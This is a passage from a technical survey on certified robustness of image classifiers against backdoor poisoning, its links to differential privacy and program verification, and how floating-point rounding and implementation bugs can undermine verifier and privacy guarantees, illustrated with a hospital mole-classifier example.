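Saxena and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it further with DP-SGD, using a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of about 128 images. For comparison, they trained a separate copy on each of 100 to 200 parts of the data.

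They report higher certified accuracy for private training on both datasets than the analysis by Liu and colleagues gives. That analysis uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant that describes the privacy loss through averages. They also certified predictions on both datasets against backdoor attacks, once with DP-SGD and once with partitioning, adding noise to the test image in each case. Another MNIST experiment covered attackers who can alter training images only slightly.

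More training weakens the certificate because false records can influence the model at every update. Under the Gaussian approximation, a prediction with probability 0.95 tolerates about 34 added or deleted CIFAR-10 images after eight passes through the data, and about 25 after fifteen. A vote of 95 to 5 among 100 partition models tolerates 44 or 45, depending on the rule for ties. Private training therefore needs a larger majority to match partitioning in this example, although each of its models can learn from the whole dataset.

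As with the fine-tuned language models, the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in the pretraining data. Pretraining also makes the task easier, so the results don't show how well the method would work for models trained from scratch.

### Four separate attack budgets

The threat models above limit how many records an attacker can change but usually allow any change to each one. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set four limits: how many training records the attacker can alter, how much each record's image can change, whether its label can change, and how much the test image can change. Their attacker can modify records but can't insert or delete them.

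The defence trains each model on a random sample of the records and adds noise to the training images and, if needed, to their labels. It also adds noise to the test image. The proof has to compare the distribution of all this noisy data before and after an attack.

An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function f (not the classifier) of the ratio of their probabilities. Because f(1) = 0, identical distributions have a divergence of zero. One example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If an attack changes the distribution by at most 0.2 in total variation, no label's vote share can change by more than 0.2. The hockey-stick divergences, a family of f-divergences, contain the same information as a privacy profile.

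The possible samples are far too numerous to compare one by one, so Rose and Oprea group them by the number of altered records they contain. Suppose the attacker alters 100 of the hospital's 10,000 photographs and the test photograph, each by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.25. Each model trains on a sample of 100 records, and the noise has σ = 0.5. If a sample contains s altered photographs, the attack moves the sample and the test photograph by a combined ℓ2 distance of at most 0.25√(s + 1).

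| Altered photographs in the sample | Share of samples | Largest change in a label's vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.38 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 0.42 or more |

The weighted average is 0.27, so a label with 95% of the votes keeps at least 68%, and the certificate covers the whole attack. Bagging without noise would fail to certify the label even against the changes to the training data alone, because its proof counts as lost the 63% of samples that contain any altered photograph, although these photographs have changed only a little. Using all the hockey-stick divergences instead of total variation can increase the certified limits further.

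The method is deliberately somewhat pessimistic, because averaging over the groups amounts to assuming that the attacker's effect is as large as it would be if everyone could see which records each model had received. For sampling without noise, this assumption does not weaken the guarantee, and the calculation reproduces the certificate of Jia and colleagues for replaced records. With noise, the true guarantee may be stronger than the calculated one.

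### RAB and BagFlip

Two older defences differ from this method mainly in what they randomise. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set and to the test image but doesn't sample records. Its certificate holds only if the total ℓ2 distance of all the changes stays within a limit. It therefore covers an attacker who alters every photograph by a tiny amount, but moderate changes to many photographs soon exceed the limit.

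Rose and Oprea compared the two on a version of MNIST that contains only 1s and 7s. They allowed changes of up to 1.0 in ℓ2 distance to each altered training image and to the test image. RAB had no useful certified accuracy once more than 0.5% of the training images were altered. The new method still certified over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images (260 of 13,007) were altered. The changes to 260 images have a combined ℓ2 distance of up to about 16. A sample of 100 images contains only two of them on average, for a combined distance of up to about 1.4, so the noise has a much smaller change to mask.

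BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) does sample records. Its noise replaces pixel values and labels with random ones, and BagFlip limits how many values change rather than by how much. That suits the white square, which counts as nine changed pixels whatever their brightness. Rose and Oprea's method gives the same certificates as BagFlip for the attacks that BagFlip covers. It also allows different noise for labels and images, which BagFlip doesn't, so BagFlip can't certify attacks on ten kinds of label when each pixel is only black or white.

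The added noise doesn't always help. On MNIST, limiting the change to each training image to 1.0 gave much larger certificates than allowing arbitrary changes, but most of this advantage disappeared at a limit of 2.0. Plain bagging was also more accurate without an attack. Adding noise to labels helped only on tasks with two classes. For telling 1s from 7s, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set, but with ten classes the damage to the labels outweighed the benefit.

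Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. Partitioning needs far fewer, and the hospital can reuse the same models for any number of photographs. Training the larger number of models may be worthwhile for a small dataset if an attacker can alter a few hundred records, but only slightly. If an attacker can submit completely false photographs, the limits on image changes don't apply, and partitioning or plain bagging is the better choice.

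### Whether privacy and robustness help each other

Private training helps against poisoning but gives no guarantee for changes to the trained model's input. Every model it could produce might change its answer when a single pixel changes.

Experiments on how private training affects robustness have had mixed results. In 2020, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets found that privately trained networks were in some settings easier to fool than ordinary ones. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They also found that poorly chosen clipping and noise settings can leave a network with gradients that are useless to an attacker. Standard attacks then fail even though changes to the input can still fool the network, so it looks more robust than it is.

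Zhang and Bu disputed in 2022 the claim that privacy must make networks less robust. With carefully chosen training settings and public pretraining, their private models withstood attacks better than non-private models that had not been trained for robustness. At ε = 2 and an ℓ2 change of 0.5, one private model was 72% accurate under attack, nine points above its non-private counterpart. These accuracies were measured under attack rather than certified, so a stronger attack could lower them. The results suggest that the earlier losses in robustness came partly from the training settings rather than from privacy itself.

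Robust training can make privacy worse. It trains the model to give the correct label for a training image and all its permitted variants, so each image influences a larger region around it. In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six robust training methods, three of them with certificates. Compared with ordinary training, robust training raised the advantage of membership inference, which is how much better the attacker does than guessing, by up to 4.5 times. The attacker can also exploit the robustness itself by perturbing a suspected training image and checking how confident the model remains.

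Making the hospital's classifier harder to fool could therefore make it easier to identify a patient whose photograph was used in training. The leak depends on how closely the model fits its training images, and private training limits it whatever the loss function. The hospital can run DP-SGD on altered images if it computes each alteration from one patient's photograph and the current parameters, then clips the resulting gradient. Each patient's influence on each step is still at most C, so the same ε applies.

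Adding noise when the model classifies a photograph happens after training, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss of a privately trained model. A single private model can therefore have a privacy guarantee for the patients in its training data and, by taking a majority vote over noisy copies of each photograph, a robustness certificate for each one. To get a poisoning certificate from the same private training, the hospital also has to estimate how often other training runs would agree, which requires training many models.

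## How far the comparison with software verification holds

Robustness certificates, differential privacy and poisoning certificates all compare two runs of the same computation on nearby inputs. Program analysts call properties of this kind relational. Their methods for ordinary programs help show which parts of software verification carry over to machine learning.

### Properties of two runs

Most specifications concern single runs. If a program must never return a negative number, one run that returns −3 proves it faulty. Other properties need two runs to show a violation. Suppose a program must never return a smaller number for a larger input. Returning 7 for 4 is allowed on its own, and so is returning 6 for 5, but together these two runs prove a fault. Researchers call a property 2-safety if two finite runs are enough to demonstrate any violation.

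Robustness for every pair of nearby images is a 2-safety property. Robustness around one photograph is simpler, because the verifier can run the model on the original, record the answer "refer", and then compare single runs on the altered images with that answer. The same holds for a poisoning certificate for a given dataset, although each run then includes training a model.

Differential privacy compares two probability distributions, and no single pair of runs can refute it. With Laplace noise, for example, any published count is possible whether or not a given patient is in the data. A tester would have to run the program many times with and without the patient's record and compare how often each result occurs. Differential privacy is therefore relational, but it isn't a 2-safety property of single runs.

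### Continuity and branches

In 2010 Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, in *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, showed how to prove automatically that small changes to a program's input cause only small changes to its output. The main difficulty is branching, because a tiny change can send the program down a different branch. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, give this example:

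if x > 2 then x/2 else −5x + 11

At x = 2 both branches give 1, so the result doesn't jump. The slopes are ½ and −5, so changing x by r changes the result by at most 5r. The analysis likewise checks that the branches agree wherever a small change can flip the condition, then takes the steepest slope of any path through the program.

A ReLU network is a program of this kind. Each ReLU is a branch, "if z > 0 then z else 0", and its two sides agree at zero. The scores are therefore continuous, and only how steeply they change matters. The final step, which returns the label with the higher score, jumps at a tie. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the same contrast in route finding, where a slight change to the road lengths changes the length of the shortest route only slightly but can change the route itself completely. A robustness certificate proves that a photograph is far enough from a tie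 that no allowed change to it will alter the label.

The analysis is sound but incomplete. It proved continuity for 11 of 13 standard algorithms and found the best possible limit on the slope for nine of those. For the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm, the true limit grows at most linearly with the graph's size, N, but the best limit the analysis could prove was exponential in N³. Abstract Gradient Training has a similar problem with long training runs.

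### Types that track sensitivity

A type is a description such as "whole number" that a compiler can check before a program runs. Reed and Pierce, in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, designed a language whose types also record how far a function can magnify a change in its input. Adapted to the hospital, their introductory example looks like this:

```
is_refer    : record → bool
filter      : (record → bool) → db ⊸ db
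size        : db ⊸ number
add_noise   : number ⊸ random number

noisy_count d = add_noise (size (filter is_refer d))
noisy_count : db ⊸ random number
```

The arrow ⊸ marks a function that never increases distances, while → marks a function with no such limit. The distance between two databases is the number of records that appear in only one of them. Removing one photograph changes the database by 1, and the filtered database and the count by at most 1 each. The last function adds Laplace noise scaled to a change of 1.

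Reed and Pierce define the distance between two random results as the largest logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities of any outcome, divided by ε. Under this definition, a function is ε-differentially private exactly when it never increases distances. The compiler derives the last line from the first four, so nobody has to write a privacy proof for this query.

A program's type also records repeated use of the data. If one round of a clustering algorithm computes three noisy totals, its type guarantees 3ε-differential privacy, and the type for two rounds guarantees 6ε. The language's built-in sum also clips each record's contribution to between −1 and 1, much as DP-SGD clips gradients.

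The types have limits. Testing whether a number is above zero has no finite sensitivity, because the language treats "true" and "false" as infinitely far apart. A programmer can still run this test on a single record, as in the filter, or on a result that already contains noise. But as Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, the types can't establish a finite bound for a program that branches on its input, such as the one with slopes of ½ and −5.

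The original language also handles only δ = 0, which excludes the Gaussian noise of DP-SGD. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Even then, adding up privacy losses over a long training run gives a much looser bound on the total than a privacy accountant would.

### Relational logic

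Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, in *Programming Language Techniques for Differential Privacy*, survey a second approach, which dates from 2012. The programmer writes statements that link the variables of two runs, and a logic determines which statements follow. For the noisy count, let n and n′ be the exact counts in the two runs, and r and r′ the published ones:

1. At the start, D and D′ differ in one record.
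2. After the count, n and n′ differ by at most 1.
3. After adding noise, the proof may treat r and r′ as equal, at a cost of ε.
4. Anything computed from r alone is then also equal in both runs, at no further cost.

The third step is valid because the probability of any published number differs between the runs by a factor of at most e^ε. If the runs end with equal outputs and the privacy losses add up to ε, the program is ε-differentially private.

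This approach can handle arguments that the types can't express, but the programmer has to supply more of the proof. *Fuzzi* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2019) combines ideas from both approaches in a three-level logic.

### One photograph, a test set or every input

Certificates differ in how much they cover and in whether they can be wrong. The table assumes that the code matches the proof.

| Claim | Covers | Method | Can the claim be false? |
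|---|---|---|---|
| This photograph keeps its label | All changes within r of one image | Bound propagation, Lipschitz networks | No |
| This photograph keeps its label | The same | Randomized smoothing | Yes, with probability up to α per certificate |
| Poisoning would not have changed this label | One image and one dataset | Partitioning, Abstract Gradient Training | No |
| Poisoning would not have changed this label | The same | Bagging, votes among private models | Yes, with a stated probability |
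| A certain share of labels are correct and certified | A test set | Counting certificates | It may differ for new images |
| One record has limited influence | Every dataset | DP-SGD | No |
| Training stays safe in nearly all sampled attacks | Attacks from a chosen distribution | Sampled barrier certificates | Yes, with a stated probability |

The δ in differential privacy is part of the guarantee itself, unlike the α in randomized smoothing, which bounds the chance that the guarantee is false.

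A rate over a test set also has a sampling error. If 66% of 10,000 test images have a correct certified label, the rate for new images from the same source is probably within one percentage point of that. With 200 test images, the margin grows to nearly seven points. Neither margin applies to images from a different source, such as a new camera at the hospital.

No useful classifier can keep its label under every change of size r to every possible image, so robustness cannot be proved for all images, although such a proof would be better. A series of changes, each smaller than r, could turn a "refer" photograph into a "harmless" one, and the label would have to change at some step. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a weaker property, confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change near the boundary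 between classes.

A Lipschitz network can satisfy a property of this kind for every image. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, the network keeps its label under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 for every possible image whose two highest scores differ by more than 0.71. Differential privacy can hold for every dataset because it limits how much probabilities change and doesn't require any particular answer to stay the same.

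### VNN-LIB 2.0

To check a property of two runs, a verifier needs a language that can express it. The verification competition has long used VNN-LIB, but version 1.0 could refer only to a single network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two copies of a network into one file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also criticise version 1.0 for lacking a precise grammar, a way to specify the type of number, and a formal definition of what a query means.

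The main part of the following query in version 2.0 concerns two runs of the example network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (<= (- X[0] U[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (>  (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.1))
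```

The query describes a counterexample, a pair of inputs at most 0.1 apart whose outputs differ by more than 0.1. No such pair exists because the network's slope never exceeds 1. When a solver proves that no such pair exists, it has proved the property for all inputs.

The keyword equal-to means that f and g are the same model file, so the solver can share its bounds between the two copies. The keyword isomorphic-to covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. The type "real" lets the solver use exact real numbers, although the running model uses rounded numbers.

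Defining what a query means is difficult because the networks are in a separate file format, ONNX, which has no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains the convolution operation in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any file format must define, and define the meaning of a query in terms of that list. They also checked their standard, VNN-LIB 2.0, for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. The standard spread quickly, and Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version.

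### Parallels and breaks

| | Ordinary software | Certified machine learning | Where the parallel breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | States which output is correct | States that outputs stay close or keep their label | A wrong answer can satisfy it |
| Abstraction | Ranges for variables | Ranges for neurons or parameters | Programmers can supply facts about a loop, but trained weights have no known purpose |
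| Composition | Each module meets its own specification | Privacy losses add up and Lipschitz constants multiply | A single layer has no specification of its own |
| Counterexamples | A failing input points to a faulty line | An altered image changes the label | There is no faulty line to correct |
| Proof reuse | A small edit affects few proofs | One privacy proof covers every dataset | Robustness needs a new proof for each image and each retrained model |

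The most important practical difference from software verification is how much a counterexample helps with repair. When Selsam and colleagues failed to prove their softplus program correct, they could see from the failed proof which expression to change. If a verifier finds a photograph on which a hospital's model fails, the hospital can add it to the training data and retrain. But retraining changes all the weights, so the earlier robustness certificates no longer apply, and the new model may fail on other photographs.

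Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists is much harder to check. Some verifiers therefore write out their reasoning for a smaller program to check, so users have to trust only the checker. Cordeiro and colleagues credit the verifier Marabou with this ability, but not α,β-CROWN, the competition's usual winner. For Marabou's proofs, researchers have built a checker that uses exact arithmetic, which is more reliable but slower.

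Differential privacy comes closest to ordinary software verification. Its proof is about the training program, which people wrote, and still holds when the data change. Its specification is also complete for its purpose, because a record's influence can be limited without defining what makes a mole dangerous.

### The specification problem

For some networks, engineers can write down the right answer. The aircraft networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark have five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One of the nine properties their designers wrote is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

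Nobody can write a precise rule for "this is a pedestrian" or "this mole is dangerous" in terms of pixel values. If someone could, there would be no need to train a network for the task. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that even the set of images a network will receive in use usually has no precise definition. Robustness certificates therefore guarantee only that the label stays the same near known images.

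The requirement that a classifier give the same label to every input within a fixed radius can be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose a dermatologist would refer a mole only because of one dark spot, 3 by 3 pixels in size and 0.2 darker than its surroundings. Removing the spot changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 0.6. A classifier certified at a radius of 1.0 must give both photographs the same label, so one of the two labels must be wrong. A smaller radius avoids this mistake but covers fewer attacks.

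A network can also reach the same label in a different way when its input changes. In *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) calls stable predictions "Not Enough!" and also considers how much each pixel influences the score. In her four-pixel example, darkening the image switches off a neuron, and the pixels' influences change from 4, 6, 5 and 5 to 1, 5, 3 and 4.

Another difficulty is connecting a proof about the network to the program around it. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap and divide the proof into three steps. For the hospital, they would be:

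1. The network keeps its label for every set of 784 pixel values in a given range.
2. The classifier, including the code that prepares the photograph, therefore keeps its label for certain changes to the original photograph.
3. The booking system that uses the classifier therefore treats patients as the hospital intended.

Suppose the preparation code shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of pixels. Changing each original pixel by at most r then changes each averaged pixel by at most r, so a certificate that covers changes of up to r in the network's input also covers them in the original photograph. If the code first crops the photograph around the mole, a slight change might move the crop and alter nearly all 784 values the network receives. The network's certificate would still be correct, but it wouldn't cover the original photograph.

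Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest starting with a requirement for the whole system. Engineers can require a car to keep a safe distance from obstacles without defining a pedestrian in pixels. They can then work out which errors of the vision network would break this rule. The hospital could require that a dermatologist sees every patient whose photograph has no certificate. It can verify this rule in ordinary code, but the rule would not catch a confident mistake that had a certificate.

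### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems that act in the world. The approach needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others must be able to check that proof. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

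Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that such guarantees can cover the most serious threats. A proof is about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology don't supply a nearly complete set of rules for the real world. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state. A proof that an AI system won't help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, would need a model of what the virus does in human bodies.

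Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Engineers already prove things about bridges and aircraft with simplified models, and a cautious model can allow for more outcomes than will occur. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an active field that does this for neural networks that control machines. The field uses differential equations as the world model and has an annual competition between tools. But a cautious model helps only if it includes everything that could go wrong, and the proof can't establish that it does.

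The certificates for images and training data are small examples of the same scheme. The threat model serves as the world model, and "the label stays the same" serves as the safety specification. Both are far simpler than anything a general AI system would need, yet vision transformers with 70,000 parameters are still hard to verify. Cordeiro and colleagues also list five features that a trustworthy toolchain needs, including a rigorous definition of queries and a link between the network and the surrounding program. In early 2025, no single tool had all five.

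Dickson's objection is therefore strong for general-purpose systems, where nobody has a suitable specification or world model. It is much weaker for a controller with a few physical inputs and well-understood surroundings, because engineers can write both and test the world model against measurements.

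## When the running code differs from the proof

A certificate describes a mathematical function. One program, the verifier, computes the certificate, and another classifies the hospital's photographs. If either program differs from the mathematics, the certificate can be false in practice even though the proof is correct. Likewise, DP-SGD is guaranteed to protect patients' privacy only if the training code clips, samples and adds noise as the privacy theorem assumes.

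### The order of additions

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 64-bit format has 53 of them, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ rounds back to 2⁵³, and the order of the additions then changes the result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic both results are 1. In the 32-bit format the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

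A neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor adds many of them in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes at once. The hospital's classifier can therefore give the same photograph slightly different scores on two machines.

### Certificates that rounding can break

Rounding errors in an ordinary network are tiny, so they can change a label only if the two highest scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could still certify it but would fail if the brightness dropped by another ten-millionth. They then took the image in the permitted set that was closest to getting a different label, and made random changes far too small to see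 until the running network changed its label. They found false certificates for all five convolution routines they tested, and each routine needed its own images.

Some verifiers round the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the interval may still miss the result that the running network computes. For example, evaluating 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 2 without any rounding, so the verifier's interval is [2, 2]. A processor that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding. It then subtracts 2⁵³ and gets 0, which is outside the interval.

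Szász and colleagues then built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, and each failed at least two of the four tests.

| Difference that the verifier had to allow for | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy case | 0 of 10 |
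| Order of additions, harder case | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 10 of 10 |

These classifiers were 98.11% accurate in some environments and 0.11% accurate in others. For one of them, the accuracy depended on whether PyTorch, running on a graphics processor, handled images singly or in batches of ten. The hardest case is more theoretical, because Szász and colleagues tried eight environments and none triggered the bad behaviour. They argue that a sound verifier should cover it anyway, since it is hard to know every order in which a complex system might carry out its operations.

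They don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect any solution to need strong assumptions about the deployed program. For example, if the program always adds in the same order, bounds computed with that order and the program's number format and rounding rules are sound. The hospital would then have to record its runtime environment and keep it fixed. It could also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, as Jia and Rinard suggest, because the order of additions doesn't change a sum of whole numbers unless the sum grows too large for the format.

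### A verified certifier

A more reliable verifier doesn't remove this gap by itself. Tobler and colleagues wrote a program that uses Lipschitz constants to certify predictions, and formally proved the program correct. It calculates with exact fractions, so it never rounds, but its proof assumes that the network doesn't round either.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this assumption matters. A Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how fast the scores can change, which leaves a margin that can absorb some rounding error. Murray still found false certificates for all three of Tobler's image classifiers, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At practical radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found no ordinary 8-bit image that refuted a certificate.

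The result changes if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray altered the digit classifier so that very large numbers arise inside it and later cancel out. In exact arithmetic this hardly affects the scores, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors are large and remain after the cancellation. The alteration lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Tobler's program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray's search refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 204 for a similarly altered classifier of clothing images and 370 for one of CIFAR-10 images. Rounding therefore poses little risk to a hospital that trains its own network, but a hospital that downloads one from a stranger can't rely on a certificate that ignores rounding.

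Murray's remedy adds an allowance for rounding to the usual Lipschitz check. The running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its scores jump however close two images are. The method therefore uses the constant L of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores for any image within the radius r. It certifies a prediction if

score gap > L·r + rounding allowance,

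where L limits how fast the gap can change. With a gap of 0.70 and L·r = 0.60, an allowance of 0.02 leaves the certificate in place, while an allowance of 0.20 removes it.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and took milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. Allowing for rounding reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in advance recovered most of the loss. The graphics-processor version of ERAN, another verifier that allows for rounding, certified almost no images for four of the five image classifiers at 32-bit precision.

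Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, but the proof takes some standard facts about matrices as axioms and assumes that the hardware follows the usual rounding rules. Users also have to trust the certifier that produced the results, a separate Python program that nobody has verified. Murray developed the proofs with AI tools. Rocq checks every step whoever wrote it, but a person still has to check that the definitions and theorems express what was intended. Murray did this for the definitions, the axioms and the main theorems.

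### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which of two verifiers is right when they disagree. Suppose the property, which is true, is that the earlier example network, y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, gives at least 1 for every x between −0.5 and 1. If the judges allow an error of 0.0001 in the input, x = −0.50005 is also accepted as an input, and there y is 0.99995. One verifier could then prove the property and another refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

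Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed such errors. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty.
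- If it violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of 10⁻⁴ in the output, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools.

ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a borderline case could still give a different result in another environment. Using a fixed version makes the judgement repeatable, but it still depends on the software.

The organisers recorded one incorrect result each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, two for SobolBox, 10 for ACT, 14 for SuperSimple, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. The published totals combine cases where a tool reports a proof although a counterexample exists with cases where it reports a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Only the first kind of mistake would lead the hospital to trust a false certificate.

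Agate's total probably consists mostly of cases of missing evidence. Agate is an unfinished tool by David Shriver, who explains that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. All the answers the organisers accepted from it were proofs.

A low total doesn't show that a tool is sound, either. SobolBox runs a network on many sample inputs and searches for the worst outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, although its developer calls such answers unsound. The organisers accepted 204 of them. A tool is normally penalised for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so a mistake on a hard problem can go unnoticed. Some benchmarks help catch these mistakes, such as SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The organisers are also considering using known answers to judge future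 results.

Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built with an AI coding assistant, came second in the competition and had no recorded incorrect results. But nobody has proved its code correct, and the competition can reveal a mistake only if another participant exposes it.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Users don't have to worry about who or what wrote a verifier if, like Marabou, it writes out a proof for a simpler program to check. For the example network, the proof could be the earlier split at x = 0. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole range and that y is at least 0.5 in each. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split, so a mistake in the search can waste time but can't make the checker accept a false proof. But a proof with millions of branches may take a lot of storage and time to check.

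Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, of the NeuralSAT team, also take this approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Ladner and colleagues say the competition may eventually require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. That would remove most of the uncertainty about the totals above.

Users would still have to trust the checker and the code that translates the network file into equations. Even a carefully checked proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover the rounding in the hospital's classifier.

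### Noise that gives away the answer

Rounding can also invalidate a differential privacy guarantee. In 2012 Mironov showed that Laplace noise from an ordinary floating-point program can reveal the number it is supposed to hide. Differential privacy requires that every published number be possible whether or not a given patient is in the data. A computer can produce only certain noise values, and the gaps between them can break this rule.

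Suppose a crude program picks u from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, calculates −ln u to two decimal places, and gives the result a random sign. It can produce noise of 0.69 but not of −0.31. If the hospital publishes a count of 20.69, the true count could be 20 but can't be 21. An observer who knows every other record then knows whether the last patient was included, and no finite ε bounds this leak. Real programs can produce far more values, but some published numbers are still possible for only one of two neighbouring datasets.

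One solution is to add only whole-number noise. Any published count can then arise from either dataset, and the program can use exact arithmetic to give each whole number the correct probability. In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) present SampCert, a system with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. They proved that its programs draw noise from exactly the discrete versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions. They also proved two Laplace programs correct, so a system can switch to whichever is faster without affecting privacy. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's programs in its differential privacy product.

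Users of SampCert still have to trust Lean, the translation of the Lean programs into the code that runs, and the source of random bits. SampCert also can't prevent other code from setting the noise too low. Using it for DP-SGD would take further work, because gradients aren't whole numbers. Developers would have to round them to a fixed grid and account for this rounding when they limit each record's influence.

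### Clipping in the wrong place

DP-SGD clips each photograph's gradient before adding the gradients up. Suppose a programmer instead averages the gradients of 100 photographs and then clips the average to length 1. The code runs without errors and the model may even be more accurate, but one photograph with a huge gradient can now reverse the clipped average, shifting it by up to 2. In the correct order, removing a photograph shifts the average by at most 1/100, so noise suited to that order is up to 200 times too small for the programmer's code.

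This kind of bug is hard to notice because the model trains normally. The model would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test, since weaker noise and looser clipping let it learn more.

### Shuffled batches

The low ε values that developers report for DP-SGD usually depend on random sampling, in which every record enters each batch independently. Many training programs instead shuffle the dataset, split it into consecutive batches and shuffle again after each pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) notes that shuffling has no tight privacy analysis.

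With 10,000 photographs and 100 batches of 100, random sampling has about a 37% chance of never drawing a given photograph, whereas shuffling puts it in exactly one batch. Suppose the noise is so weak that an observer would recognise the photograph's effect in any batch. If she sees no trace of it after 100 steps, then with shuffling she knows it wasn't in D, but with random sampling it might have been in D and never drawn.

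Chua and colleagues showed in 2024 that the difference can be substantial. In the earlier hospital example, 1,000 steps with σ = 4 and random sampling gave ε of about 0.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the hospital shuffles instead, each photograph takes part in exactly 10 steps, one per pass. A simple calculation that ignores the random order then gives ε of about 3.3 (for neighbouring datasets in which a blank replaces the photograph). The true value may be lower, but the hospital can't use a theorem about random sampling to claim 0.3. It should either sample as the theorem assumes or report the weaker guarantee.

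### Bugs in privacy libraries

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and report 13 violations. Their method can see part of the program's inner workings, so they call it a grey-box audit. It runs the program twice:

1. In the first run, on a dataset D, the audit records what goes into and comes out of every step that adds noise.
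2. In the second run, on a neighbouring dataset D′, each of these steps returns the result recorded in the first run, and all other random choices also stay the same.
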